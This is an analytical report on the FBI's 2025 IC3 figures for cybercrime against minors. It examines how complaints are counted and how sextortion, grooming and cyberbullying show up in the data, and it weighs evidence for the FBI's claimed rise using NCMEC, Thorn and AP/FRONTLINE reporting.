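# The rise in cybercrime against minors reported in the FBI's 2025 Internet Crime Report

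## How the FBI collects and sorts complaints about online crime

The FBI takes reports of online crime from the public through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which publishes the totals once a year. In the *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, the FBI wrote that recent trends indicated "a serious rise in cybercrimes targeting minors" (people aged 17 or younger), driven by sextortion, cyberbullying and online grooming.

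The reported rise in cybercrime against minors could mean that more children became victims or that more of them (or their parents) filed reports. It is also unclear how much artificial intelligence, which has its own chapter in the same report, contributed to the rise. Answering both questions depends on what a complaint is and how IC3 counts it.

The FBI set up the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in May 2000. IC3 received 49,711 complaints in 2001 and now receives almost 3,000 a day. For 2025, the FBI counted 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in reported losses. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives 859,532 complaints for 2024, which means complaints rose by 17 percent. Most of them have nothing to do with children. Phishing was the most common complaint, fake investments caused the largest losses, and people over 60 lost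 more than any other age group. Complainants aged 17 or younger accounted for 13,168 complaints, about 1.3 percent of the total.

CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) says the report was released on a Tuesday, which would be 7 April 2026, while Crowdfund Insider's *FBI Warns of Surging Cryptocurrency and AI-Driven Fraud Costing US Consumers Billions* (2026) gives 6 April. CyberScoop also noted that the figures are based entirely on what people chose to submit, and that an unknown number of victims never report anything.

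### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose a 16-year-old boy has sent a nude picture to someone he thought was a girl his own age. Within minutes, the stranger threatens to send it to all the boy's followers unless he pays $200. The boy finds ic3.gov, the FBI's website for reporting online crime.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) tells visitors to its home page to report crimes against children to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) instead, but they can still file a complaint with IC3. According to IC3's *Frequently Asked Questions*, complaints may come from anyone who believes a cyber-enabled crime has affected them or from anyone acting on another person's behalf.

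The form that IC3 had online in June 2026, which may differ from the one people used during 2025, has seven steps. The boy confirms that he was the one affected and that he is 17 or younger. He states whether he lost money, gives what he knows about the stranger, and describes what happened in at most 3,500 characters. He cannot attach a screenshot. At the end he types his full name under a warning that false information can bring a fine or prison. The Department of Justice's *Report Fraud to the FBI* (2026), a guide from its elder-fraud hotline, says that users need a laptop or desktop computer, not a phone, and cannot save a partly completed form. It advises them to focus on transactions and the scammer's contact details, and to keep the narrative short. The form and this advice suit a defrauded adult with bank records better than a frightened teenager.

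An IC3 analyst then assigns the complaint one crime type, and IC3 counts it only in that category. The 2025 tables list 26 crime types. The boy's complaint is extortion, which the FBI defines as the unlawful extraction of money or property through intimidation or undue exercise of authority. Extortion can include threats of public exposure. If the stranger had also broken into the boy's account and harassed him for a month, the analyst would still have to choose one type, and a complaint counted as extortion would not be included in the harassment figures.

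The analyst may also add descriptors. A descriptor is an extra label that IC3 uses for tracking, and a complaint must have a crime type before it can have one. There are three in the 2025 report:

- Cryptocurrency, for complaints that contain some reference to virtual currency.
- AI Related, for complaints that contain a reference to artificial intelligence.
- Crimes Against Children, for complaints about the sexual abuse or exploitation of someone aged 17 or younger. Until 2024 this was a crime type.

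The boy's complaint gets the Crimes Against Children descriptor. It would also qualify as AI Related if he had written that the girl's photos looked AI-generated, even if they were real. If the photos were AI-generated and he didn't notice, nothing in his complaint would qualify it for that label. Descriptors are assigned in addition to crime types, so adding the Crimes Against Children total to the extortion total would count him twice.

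IC3 does not investigate. Its analysts forward complaints to law enforcement and partner agencies, which decide for themselves whether to act.

### Rules that affect the totals

The FBI counts complaints, and some people file more than one. For example, IC3 requires people with new information to submit a new complaint. In Appendix C of its report, the FBI says that it removes duplicate losses as far as possible, but it does not say that it removes duplicate complaints.

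Age is optional too, and the FBI leaves complaints without one out of its age tables. The published age bands add up to 789,768 complaints, which leaves 218,829, more than a fifth of the total, with no age. The June 2026 form has a compulsory question about being 17 or younger. If the 2025 form also had it, the count of minors should be more complete than the other age figures.

There is a similar gap in the counts by crime type. The counts for all 26 types add up to 768,452, about 240,000 short of the total, and the appendices contain no explanation. One of IC3's state tables has a row called "No Lead Value", which may include the missing complaints. The shortfall is much smaller among complaints from minors, at about 4 percent.

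The FBI describes its figures as an assessment at one point in time, open to revision as investigators or analysts learn more. One complaint evidently changed category within the report itself. Between two tables on people aged 60 and over, the threats-of-violence totals differ by one complaint and $149,200, and the tech-support totals differ by the same amounts in the opposite direction.

### When a parent files for a child

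The FBI uses the word "complainant" in two ways. In Appendix C, it means the person who files the complaint. On the form and in the IC3 guidance, it means the person affected by the crime, and anyone filling in the form for them gives contact details separately. The difference rarely matters when adults report their own losses, but it matters for children because someone else may file for them.

If the boy's mother files for him and follows the form, she answers that she was not the one affected, enters her own contact details, and then describes her son as the complainant, aged 16. The complaint goes into the 17-or-younger table. If she lists herself as the complainant, aged 45, it goes into the 40–49 band, and only the Crimes Against Children descriptor still connects it to a child. Under the FBI's rule, analysts can apply that descriptor when someone from another age group reports a crime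 against a child.

Adults seem to report on a child's behalf often. In 2025 the FBI counted 7,239 complaints with the Crimes Against Children descriptor, of which 5,200 came from complainants aged 17 or younger. The other 2,039, more than a quarter, came from older complainants or from people whose age IC3 did not have. Ninety-four of them came from people aged 60 or over. The IC3 table mentioned above, which covers a single unnamed state, lists 122 "victims", all with the Crimes Against Children descriptor. Three of them are over 60, presumably grandparents or other adults reporting for a child.

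The 17-or-younger table misses some crimes against children because the complaint lists an adult's age. It may also count some crimes twice, when a parent and child each file a complaint. The first error lowers the count and the second would raise it, but the published figures don't show which is larger.

### Sextortion, grooming and cyberbullying

None of the three crimes that the FBI named as drivers is an IC3 crime type or descriptor.

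Sextortion means threatening to share someone's sexual images unless they send money, more images or something else. When the demand is for money, it is usually called financial sextortion. According to the FBI, the offender sometimes makes the threat at first contact, claiming to already have a revealing picture of the victim. More often, the victim believes they are talking to someone their own age who wants a relationship, or to someone offering something of value, and the threats begin once the offender has a picture or video. Many victims are then too ashamed or afraid to ask for help.

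The FBI's use of the term "sextortion" is not entirely consistent. *FBI Warns About the Dangers of Sextortion Schemes Against Minors* (Smith, 2026) relays an FBI warning from Kansas City that describes sextortion as an adult convincing someone under 18 to share sexual pictures or perform sexual acts on camera. That definition includes no threat and is closer to what most people would call grooming.

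The FBI's definition of extortion covers "money or property", so a demand for money fits this crime type well, but a demand for more pictures fits less well. The appendices contain no rule for such cases.

Online grooming means winning a child's trust online to exploit the child sexually. NCMEC and US reporting law use a wider term, online enticement. NCMEC's *Online Enticement* defines this as communicating over the internet with someone believed to be a child, with intent to commit a sexual offence or abduction, and explicitly includes sextortion in the definition. NCMEC therefore puts two of the FBI's three drivers, grooming and sextortion, in one category, which affects any comparison of the two organisations' figures.

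IC3 has no obvious category for grooming. Its romance-fraud category covers cases where an offender tricks someone into handing over or laundering money, information or valuables. A grooming complaint that involves none of this probably goes under "Other", with the Crimes Against Children descriptor attached. The single-state table is consistent with this, since 68 of its 122 complaints are extortion and the other 54 are "Other".

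Cyberbullying is repeated harassment or humiliation through phones, games or social media, often by peers. Much of it is not a crime. IC3 most likely classifies the complaints it does receive about cyberbullying as Harassment/Stalking, which requires repeated conduct aimed at a specific person, or as Threats of Violence. Neither category separates complaints about classmates from complaints about adult strangers.

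The FBI's tables don't give enough detail to check each of the factors it says are driving the rise. The bureau publishes a separate count of sextortion by age, but the youngest group is everyone under 20, so it includes 18- and 19-year-olds. It publishes no count for grooming or cyberbullying.

### NCMEC and the CyberTipline

NCMEC is a private non-profit that helps find missing children and works against child sexual exploitation. IC3's *I want to report* page lists it as one of three places to take a report, alongside IC3 and the National Threat Operations Center, the FBI unit that handles public tips about violent crime, terrorism and national security. In an August 2026 notice, IC3 also directed victims of stolen explicit content to a dedicated page, where they state whether they were under 18 in the images.

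Since 1998 NCMEC has run the CyberTipline, the designated US system for reporting suspected online child sexual exploitation. It receives far more reports than IC3. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* puts the year's total at 21.3 million, of which members of the public sent 170,193, or less than 1%, and technology companies sent the rest. Federal law requires US companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that they become aware of on their services, and the REPORT Act of 2024 extended this duty to online enticement and child sex trafficking. The CyberTipline can therefore receive a report even if the child has told no one, whereas IC3 depends on someone filling in a complaint form.

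NCMEC's *The CyberTipline* (2026) describes how analysts handle a report. They work out what kind of exploitation is involved, whether a child may be in imminent danger and where the incident is happening. They use software to recognise abuse images already in circulation, so they can pick out children nobody has identified yet. Then they make the information available to the right agency, which may be local police, one of the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces in each state, a foreign police force or the FBI. The boy's complaint to the FBI can therefore go to NCMEC and then back to the FBI.

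The report goes to NCMEC because its staff can ask a platform to take the boy's picture down. In 2025 NCMEC sent more than 172,000 such notices, and removal took 2.6 days on average. IC3, by contrast, doesn't accept attachments, and its rapid-response team exists to freeze stolen money.

The FBI says only that IC3 refers complaints to NCMEC "when appropriate". In 2025 IC3 referred more than 5,700 submissions involving minors, well below the 7,239 complaints with the Crimes Against Children descriptor. The FBI does not explain the difference. The same case can also appear in both IC3's and NCMEC's figures if a boy complains to IC3 about an account that the platform has already reported to NCMEC.

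## What minors reported in 2025

People aged 17 or younger filed 13,168 complaints with IC3 in 2025 and reported losing $12,988,892, according to the FBI. Their average loss was $986 per complaint, compared with $20,699 for complainants of all ages and $38,500 for those aged 60 and over. Minors filed about 1.3% of all complaints and accounted for about 0.06% of reported losses.

The state table for minors adds up to 11,132 complaints. The remaining complaints, roughly 2,000, came from abroad or from people who gave no state. California, Texas, Florida and New York had the most, as expected from their large populations.

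The table below lists the seven crime types minors reported most often, followed by three rarer ones with large losses. The shares and averages are calculated from the FBI's totals.

| Crime type | Complaints | Share of complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 5,151 | 39.1% | $468,831 | $91 |
| Personal data breach | 1,510 | 11.5% | $500,264 | $331 |
| Other | 1,460 | 11.1% | $1,810,134 | $1,240 |
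| Harassment/stalking | 1,053 | 8.0% | $203,807 | $194 |
| Phishing/spoofing | 878 | 6.7% | $77,852 | $89 |
| Non-payment/non-delivery | 825 | 6.3% | $648,538 | $786 |
| Threats of violence | 251 | 1.9% | $1,547 | $6 |
| Investment | 237 | 1.8% | $4,743,664 | $20,015 |
| Government impersonation | 99 | 0.8% | $1,412,003 | $14,263 |
| Data breach | 9 | 0.1% | $1,693,400 | $188,156 |
| Sixteen other types | 1,158 | 8.8% | $1,428,352 | $1,233 |
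| No type listed | 537 | 4.1% | $500 | $1 |
| Total | 13,168 | 100% | $12,988,892 | $986 |

The "no type listed" row is not in the FBI's report. The counts for the 26 crime types add up to 12,631, which is 537 short of the total, and the FBI doesn't explain the gap. The losses for those types add up to only $500 less than the total losses, so hardly any of the missing complaints can have involved lost money.

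Among the same complaints, 5,200 also had the Crimes Against Children descriptor, 950 had Cryptocurrency and 355 had AI Related.

### Extortion is common, but most of the money is elsewhere

Extortion made up 39 percent of minors' complaints in 2025, compared with 9 percent of complaints from all ages. Harassment and stalking made up 8 percent of minors' complaints, compared with 2 percent overall. Phishing, the most common complaint overall, accounted for 19 percent of all complaints but only 7 percent of those from minors.

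Minors' losses are distributed very differently from their complaints. Extortion accounts for under 4 percent of the losses, while investment fraud accounts for more than a third, from just 237 complaints. Investment fraud, government impersonation, and data breaches together account for 60 percent of the losses but only 345 complaints (2.6 percent of the total). Without those 345, the average loss falls from $986 to about $400.

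Minors filed nine data-breach complaints, which account for $1.69 million, or 13 percent of the losses minors reported. This seems odd because the FBI's definition of a data breach excludes break-ins to personal computers and accounts, so the complaints should be about an organisation's systems, which few people under 18 run. One complaint with a mistyped age or amount could explain most of the $1.69 million. Reported losses also varied widely by state. Minors in Georgia filed 317 complaints and reported almost $3.1 million in losses, nearly a quarter of the national total for minors, while minors in Maryland filed 224 complaints and reported $14,395.

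A few large cases can greatly change the total losses reported for minors, and the average is a poor guide to the loss in a typical complaint. The FBI includes complaints with no loss in the average and does not publish a median.

Many of the smaller losses come from ordinary consumer fraud. Minors filed 825 complaints about goods that never arrived or buyers who never paid, and 246 about fake jobs, with an average loss of $434. Another 164 were about overpayment scams, in which someone sends the victim money and asks them to pass part of it on. Minors filed 7.5 percent of all overpayment complaints, but only 1.3 percent of complaints overall. Teenagers looking for casual work or selling things online may be easy targets, though the tables can't confirm this.

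### How minors paid

Gift cards and prepaid cards made up 31 percent of the transactions minors reported, more than any other payment method. Peer-to-peer transfers through apps such as Venmo and Cash App made up 20 percent, debit and credit cards 15 percent, cryptocurrency 10 percent and wire transfers 6 percent. Cheques, cash, money orders and other methods made up the rest.

Gift cards suit this kind of crime because a teenager can buy one with cash and send the code to the offender in a message. Neither needs a bank account in their own name, and the money is hard to recover once someone has used the code.

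The FBI's chart shows how often minors used each payment method, not how much money they sent. Minors used cryptocurrency in a tenth of the transactions, but the 950 complaints that mention it account for $5.6 million in losses, or 43 percent of the total. Some of that money may have moved by other means, since the cryptocurrency label applies to any complaint that refers to virtual currency.

The chart also combines all crime types, so it doesn't show how children pay extortionists in particular. Thorn, a US non-profit that researches online child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), and 285 of them had experienced sextortion before they turned 18. Among those who faced a demand for money, 79 percent reported paying through payment apps, 23 percent with gift cards and 20 percent in cryptocurrency. Some evidently used more than one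 method, as the percentages add up to more than 100.

Payment apps ranked well above gift cards in the survey, the reverse of the FBI's order. But only about 60 respondents had faced a demand for money, and some were describing events from years earlier. The FBI figures also include payments for undelivered trainers and fake investments, so both sources could be right.

### Why dollar losses are a poor measure of harm

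A complaint from the 16-year-old boy in the earlier example would add $200 to the losses the FBI reports if he paid his blackmailer the $200 demanded, but nothing if he refused and the blackmailer sent the picture to everyone at his school.

Many sextortion offenders don't ask for money. In the Thorn survey, 39 percent of sextortion victims reported demands for more sexual images of themselves, 31 percent reported demands to meet in person, and 25 percent reported demands to stay in or return to a relationship. Only 22 percent reported a demand for money. Victims could report several demands, so these groups overlap. Boys were more than twice as likely as girls to face financial sextortion, while girls and LGBTQ+ young people were the most likely to face demands for images. Dollar losses therefore probably miss more of the harm to girls than to boys.

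Dollar losses also leave out what victims did in response. Thorn found that 18 percent of victims sent more sexual images, 17 percent performed acts on camera and 15 percent harmed themselves. One in ten met the offender for sexual activity.

Even when the demand is for money, the financial loss may be the smallest part of the harm. The average loss reported in extortion complaints from minors is $91. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who killed themselves after financial sextortion.

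The size of a loss also depends on how much money the victim has. The FBI's separate count of sextortion by age makes this fairly clear:

| Age | Sextortion complaints | Reported losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $1,297,653 | $115 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | $7,282,686 | $330 |
| 30–39 | 11,855 | $8,063,178 | $680 |
| 40–49 | 7,791 | $6,507,936 | $835 |
| 50–59 | 5,139 | $6,186,794 | $1,204 |
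| 60 and over | 6,121 | $14,894,547 | $2,433 |

The average loss per complaint rises with every age band, and people aged 60 and over lost about 21 times as much as people under 20. Teenagers probably lose less because they have less money for offenders to take, not because sextortion harms them less.

Some of the worst crimes may involve no payment. Alongside its claim of a serious rise, the FBI names 764, a violent online network that coerces children into self-harm, animal cruelty and suicidal acts on live streams, sometimes leading to the child's death. The FBI doesn't count complaints about 764 separately. They could fall under extortion, harassment or threats of violence, depending on what the child describes.

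### Sextortion

The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025. Of the three drivers the FBI named, sextortion is the only one it counts separately. The age bands above add up to 64,283, so more than 10,000 of these submissions did not include an age.

Sextortion dominates what minors report to IC3, but most people who report it are adults. People in their twenties filed 22,061 sextortion complaints, nearly twice as many as everyone under 20.

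The under-20 age group includes 18- and 19-year-olds, but the tables allow a rough estimate of how many sextortion complaints came from minors. People under 20 filed 13,110 extortion complaints, of which minors filed 5,151 and 18- and 19-year-olds filed the other 7,959. People under 20 also filed 11,316 sextortion complaints. If IC3 counts all of these as extortion, minors filed between 3,357 and 5,151 of them. The lower figure assumes that every extortion complaint from 18- and 19-year-olds was about sextortion, and the upper figure assumes the same for minors. If sextortion also made up the same share of extortion complaints in both groups (about 86 percent), minors filed around 4,450.

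The true number could fall outside the estimated range if analysts classify some complaints about demands for images as harassment or "Other".

The subtraction also shows that 18- and 19-year-olds filed more extortion complaints than all minors combined. Offenders may target them more. They may also be more likely to report to the FBI, since IC3's advice to report to NCMEC instead applies only to crimes against children.

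### Cyberbullying

Harassment/stalking and threats of violence, the two categories closest to cyberbullying, together make up about 10 percent of minors' complaints. That figure will include some complaints about adult strangers and leave out some about classmates. For example, if a classmate threatens to share a nude picture unless the victim pays, the complaint probably counts as extortion.

In Thorn's survey, 36 percent of sextortion victims knew the offender in person, and nearly half of those said the offender was a current or former friend or someone from school. Of all the victims, 38 percent believed the offender was also a minor.

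There were 1,510 complaints about personal data breaches, more than the 1,304 about harassment and threats, not all of which were necessarily about cyberbullying. The FBI didn't name data breaches as a driver of the rise, but they may overlap with the crimes it did name. Its definition covers cases where someone copies, views or steals an individual's sensitive data, which would include taking nude pictures from a hacked account. In the Thorn survey, 12 percent of sextortion victims said the offender had obtained the images by hacking a device or account. The tables don't show how many of the 1,510 complaints involved stolen nude pictures and how many involved, say, a stolen gaming account.

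### Online grooming

The closest figure to a count of grooming is the 5,200 complaints from minors with the Crimes Against Children descriptor, but these include sextortion. If analysts gave the descriptor to every minor's sextortion complaint, the estimate above would leave between about 50 and 1,850 complaints for grooming and every other kind of sexual abuse, which is too wide a range to be much use.

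Grooming complaints that don't involve extortion probably fall under "Other", which accounts for 11 percent of minors' complaints, compared with 2 percent for all ages. That difference is consistent with the category including offences specific to children. But the category also includes $1.8 million in losses, so a good part of it must involve other kinds of offences.

IC3 probably receives reports of a smaller share of grooming cases than of sextortion cases. It advises going to NCMEC in both kinds of case when the victim is a minor, but a demand for money looks more like the fraud IC3 was set up to handle.

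### Crimes Against Children complaints and referrals to NCMEC

Of the 7,239 complaints with the Crimes Against Children descriptor, 2,039 fall outside the 17-or-younger group, and adults reporting for a child presumably filed many of those. Among sextortion reports from the public where the relationship to the victim was known, NCMEC (2026) found that 94 percent came from the child or a parent, and that children sent most of the reports. If the same is true at IC3, the tables for minors should include most of the sextortion complaints about children. They might miss more of the grooming complaints, especially those about children too young to fill in a form.

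The losses suggest that not every adult complaint with this descriptor comes from a worried relative. Reported losses total $6,694,350 across all ages, but minors account for only $298,240 of that, an average of $57 each. The 94 complainants aged 60 and over reported losing $5,806,300, an average of almost $62,000 each. It seems unlikely that children lost that money. Some of these older complainants were probably victims of fraud or blackmail in cases that also involved a child, but the FBI doesn't say.

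IC3 referred more than 5,700 complaints to NCMEC, but minors filed 5,200 complaints with the Crimes Against Children descriptor. IC3 must therefore have referred some complaints that adults filed, some that lacked the descriptor, or both.

The 5,700 referrals probably include grooming and other abuse as well as sextortion. CyberScoop described them as part of the 75,000 sextortion reports, and the two figures do appear next to each other in the report's section on sextortion. But the FBI doesn't say the referrals were all for sextortion, and it repeats the figure on its page about minors without tying it to any one crime. Minors filed only 5,151 extortion complaints of any kind. If all the referrals were for sextortion, and sextortion counts as extortion, at least 550 of them would have to come from adults or people of unknown age, even if IC3 had referred every one of the minors' complaints.

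By coincidence, NCMEC also reports "more than 5,700" for 2025, but that figure counts reports that victims sent directly to its CyberTipline, not the FBI's referrals.

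## The FBI's case for a serious rise

The FBI claimed a serious rise alongside its 2025 figures for complainants aged 17 or younger, but it gave no 2024 figure for comparison. Its 2024 report had chapters on older victims and cryptocurrency but none on minors. The youngest group the FBI published counts for in both years is people under 20. Minors filed 42 percent of that group's complaints in 2025, and 18- and 19-year-olds filed the rest.

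### Complaints from people under 20

People under 20 filed 17,993 complaints in 2024, according to the FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report*, and 31,254 in 2025. This 74 percent increase was the steepest of any age group.

| Age | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 17,993 | 31,254 | +74% |
| 20–29 | 71,399 | 112,069 | +57% |
| 30–39 | 108,899 | 153,293 | +41% |
| 40–49 | 112,755 | 167,066 | +48% |
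| 50–59 | 84,540 | 124,820 | +48% |
| 60 and over | 147,127 | 201,266 | +37% |
| All complaints | 859,532 | 1,008,597 | +17% |

A larger share of complainants gave their age in 2025, so every age group grew faster than the total, and the raw figures overstate the rise. That doesn't explain why the youngest group grew most, unless people under 20 were especially likely to start giving their age.

Most of the increase came from the kinds of crime the FBI blamed for it. The table below covers the under-20 group only.

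| Crime type | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 6,540 | 13,110 | +100% |
| Harassment/stalking | 548 | 1,827 | +233% |
| Threats of violence | 118 | 508 | +331% |
| Personal data breach | 1,335 | 2,601 | +95% |

Extortion, harassment and threats are the crime types closest to sextortion and cyberbullying. Together they account for 8,239 of the 13,261 additional complaints, or 62 percent, and extortion alone accounts for half.

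Complaints about ordinary consumer fraud from the under-20 group mostly grew more slowly, which suggests that young people hadn't simply started using IC3 more for everything. Complaints about undelivered goods and missing payments rose by 39 percent in this group, complaints about fake jobs rose by 38 percent, and complaints about overpayment scams fell slightly. But investment fraud complaints more than doubled, and phishing complaints (including spoofing) rose sevenfold, from 330 to 2,380.

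Among people under 60, the youngest group also had the steepest rises in harassment and threats. Extortion grew faster among people in their thirties and forties, by more than 150 percent.

The loss figures are of little use for measuring a trend. The FBI's total for the under-20 group rose from $22.5 million in 2024 to $67.1 million in 2025, but the 2024 total is probably wrong, because that year's losses by crime type add up to $40.7 million. Extortion losses fell from $2.08 million to $1.72 million while complaints doubled, so the average loss per complaint dropped from $318 to $131. Either victims paid less, or more of them reported without having paid anything.

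### Sextortion complaints at all ages

Sextortion complaints from people of all ages appear to have risen two years in a row. CyberScoop's *10 key numbers from the 2024 FBI IC3 report* (2025) puts the 2024 total at 54,936, up 59 percent from 2023, with $33.5 million in losses. In 2025 the FBI received more than 75,000 complaints, up about 37 percent. Complainants who gave their age reported losing $44.2 million.

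The two totals may not cover the same crimes. CyberScoop describes the 2024 figure as "sextortion and other forms of extortion", while the FBI describes the 2025 figure as sextortion alone. The 2024 figure can't include every form of extortion, because IC3 received 86,415 extortion complaints that year. If it included some other extortion, sextortion rose by more than 37 percent.

There is also reason to suspect that the true rise was smaller. Total extortion complaints increased by only 2,714, or 3 percent, in 2025, while the sextortion figure increased by about 20,000. Either other kinds of extortion fell sharply, or the FBI counted sextortion more broadly in 2025 than before.

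Complaints about crimes against children were already rising before the FBI changed how it counts them. IC3 received 2,587 in 2022, 2,361 in 2023 and 4,472 in 2024. The 2025 figure of 7,239 is based on the new descriptor, so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

The FBI's case has support beyond complaint counts. Investigators, journalists and victims have described how these crimes work, and their accounts give some reasons to think more people are committing them.

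### How financial sextortion works

The Associated Press (AP) and FRONTLINE, a documentary series on US public television, spoke to both the victim and the offender in one case. In AP/FRONTLINE's *A Canadian Teen Was Blackmailed After Sending Nude Images* (2026), a teenager recalls sending a nude photo to someone he took for a girl. The person then demanded money and threatened to post the photo to his family, friends and boss. When he sent $500 and asked whether they were done, the person replied, "Not just yet."

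According to the FBI, sextortion can start on any site, app, messaging platform or game where people meet. The demand for money usually leaves the victim little time to think. The Canadian teenager said his mind went blank and he couldn't take in what was happening. With a day to consider it, he might have told someone or realised that paying would not make him safe. After the first payment, the offender still has the picture and knows the victim can pay.

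AP reported that sextortion increasingly targets boys, and Thorn's survey found that boys were more than twice as likely as girls to face demands for money. One likely reason is that the offender needs someone who will quickly send a picture to a stranger, whether or not he has any sexual interest in that person. A fake profile of a teenage girl may be an easy way to find such people. Boys may also be less wary if most of the warnings they have heard about online predators were about girls.

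Besides shame and fear, victims have a practical reason to stay silent. To get his parents' help, a boy must tell them about the picture, and he may have been willing to pay to keep it from them. The Canadian teenager had turned 18 by the time AP contacted him and still hadn't discussed it with his family.

Because of this silence, the number of complaints is probably well below the number of victims. But victims were silent in 2024 too, so under-reporting doesn't show that the crime grew in 2025.

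### The offenders AP found in Nigeria

The person behind the girl's profile was a student in his early twenties in Lagos. AP calls him Ayomide and withheld his full name, as it did for the other offenders who agreed to talk. He shared chat histories from several of his scams, including the one with the Canadian teenager. He said he felt bad, but that "as a man, you have to make money".

Ayomide is a Yahoo Boy, the Nigerian term for an online scammer. He said his friends taught him to blackmail foreigners using his phone. Other beginners join Hustle Kingdoms, groups of young men who live and work together under an experienced scammer who takes a share of their earnings. AP/FRONTLINE found that universities have also become training grounds.

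More than 90 percent of Nigerian workers have no stable, formal job, and many of the country's scammers see the work as a temporary way to get through university or save money. Popular songs celebrate them. Adedeji Oyenuga, a criminologist at Lagos State University, told AP that there was pride in being a Yahoo Boy, not shame. But the head of Nigeria's financial crimes commission has called Yahoo Boys a "national shame", according to AP's summary in the Daily Sitka Sentinel, *Takeaways from the AP and FRONTLINE investigation into sextortion* (2026).

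These accounts make a real rise more plausible. A new offender needs only a phone and a friend who can show him what to do, and he can contact victims in any country. Many young men in Lagos have both, and a reason to want the money. But none of this was new in 2025, and interviews with a few offenders can't show how many others there are or whether their number is growing.

The involvement of larger criminal groups is better evidence of growth. Interpol and the International Justice Mission, a non-profit, told AP that sextortion had become profitable enough to attract organised crime in West Africa and Southeast Asia. The non-profit traced reports of child sextortion to scam compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar. The FBI blames criminal organisations in Southeast Asia for most cryptocurrency investment fraud, and says they use trafficked people as forced labour. Organisations that already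 have workers, phones and ways to move money could add sextortion fairly easily.

Charles Smith, the FBI's attaché in Abuja, Nigeria, told AP that offenders were "becoming more and more aggressive". Arrests have followed in West Africa. In December 2026, allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reported on a US Justice Department statement about sextortion groups in Nigeria and Côte d'Ivoire. Dozens of men face arrest or prosecution over schemes that targeted thousands of people, including minors, in the United States, Canada and four European countries.

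### Payment accounts and private messages

AP found that offenders in Nigeria collected money from teenagers in North America through gift cards and the PayPal accounts of money mules, who receive stolen money and pass it on. Gift and prepaid cards were also the payment method that minors reported most often to the FBI in 2025. PayPal told AP that it invests heavily in stopping suspicious activity and that it had deleted, soon after their creation, three mule accounts that AP identified.

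Offenders commonly find victims through direct messages on social media and then persuade them to move to an encrypted chat. Lauren Coffren, who runs NCMEC's exploited children division, told AP that offenders try to do this immediately, which makes the cases hard to piece together.

End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and receiver read a message, so the company that runs the service can't report abuse in it unless a user tells the company. Meta finished making this the default on Facebook Messenger in 2024. NCMEC said the spread of such encryption contributed to a 19 percent fall in reports that year. Meta told AP that it had waited to make the change until it had safety features that work in encrypted chats.

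This matters for the FBI's case because reports from technology companies can fall even when abuse does not. IC3 complaints come from victims and their families, who can describe a message even if the company could not read it. The two counts can therefore move in opposite directions while the amount of crime stays the same.

AP also blamed a change at TikTok. In 2025 TikTok began letting users exchange images in direct messages, and reports of financial sextortion on the platform then "skyrocketed", according to data the Canadian hotline Cybertip.ca shared with AP. TikTok's US company replied that it reminds users to send images only to people they trust. It also said that its messages are not end-to-end encrypted, which it said makes the platform less attractive to offenders.

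AP presents both cases as examples of greater privacy making teenagers more vulnerable. TikTok could still read the messages, though, and its change instead gave offenders a way to obtain pictures without leaving the app. Some offenders may have moved to TikTok from other services, in which case reports about TikTok would rise faster than sextortion as a whole.

AP's *As teen sextortion surges, US tech companies' choices make abuse harder to stop* (2026), published alongside the main investigation, concludes that recent changes by technology companies have not stopped the surge.

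### When the offender steals the picture

Some victims never sent the offender anything. In August 2026 the FBI warned about criminals who break into people's accounts to find intimate images. Victims may have taken the picture for a partner or never meant to share it, and they may not know about the break-in until they receive a threat.

Complaints about personal data breaches, the IC3 category that would cover the theft of intimate images, almost doubled among people under 20 in 2025 but rose by only 30 percent among people aged 20 to 59. The FBI doesn't say how many of these complaints involved intimate images, but some victims in Thorn's survey blamed hacking, so such thefts could be a noticeable part of the increase.

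An offender can also make threats without having a real picture. He may be bluffing, or he may have used AI to make a sexual image from an ordinary photo. The victim can't easily tell which, and may be just as frightened either way.

Stolen images also complicate the count of minors. On its page for reporting them, IC3 asks whether the victim was under 18 in the picture, but that victim may now be an adult. If someone blackmails a 25-year-old woman with a picture of her at 15, the crime involves an image of a child, but her complaint belongs in the 20–29 age group.

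### Suicides after sextortion

NCMEC has counted at least three dozen suicides after financial sextortion, counting only teenage boys in the United States. Paul Raffile, a cybersecurity analyst, has counted more than 60 such suicides among people under 18 worldwide since the end of 2021, according to AP/FRONTLINE. In its December 2026 statement, the Justice Department directly linked 13 offenders to cases that ended in the deaths of American children.

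All of these counts are probably too low. A family may not know about the blackmail unless someone finds the messages, and the victim may have hidden or deleted them. Even when investigators find the messages, it is hard to attribute a suicide to blackmail because suicides rarely have one cause.

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Eau Claire and Florida Atlantic University found that teenagers who had experienced sextortion were nine times more likely than others to attempt suicide. Sextortion may not account for all of that difference, because teenagers who are already lonely or depressed are more likely to attempt suicide and may also be more likely to trust a stranger online. But the Canadian teenager's panic, and how quickly a demand can follow a picture, suggest that sextortion could also endanger a child who had seemed well.

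The deaths are the FBI's best reason to call the problem serious, and this evidence doesn't depend on whether anyone filed a complaint. They are weaker evidence of a rise, because Raffile's count covers about five years and NCMEC's is a running total. Neither shows whether more children died in 2025 than in 2024.

### Where cyberbullying becomes a crime

Cyberbullying often comes from people the victim knows. A child can't easily escape it at home because the messages arrive on their phone. Other pupils can also copy a humiliating post faster than anyone can remove it. Unlike a stranger who wants money, classmates may have no demand the victim could meet to make them stop.

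The two IC3 crime types closest to cyberbullying are harassment/stalking and threats of violence. The FBI defines harassment and stalking as repeated words or actions that have no legitimate purpose and aim to annoy, alarm or distress a specific person. It also includes a course of conduct that would make a reasonable person fear for their safety or suffer substantial emotional distress. A threat of violence is an expression of an intention to inflict pain, injury, self-harm or death, and it doesn't have to be repeated.

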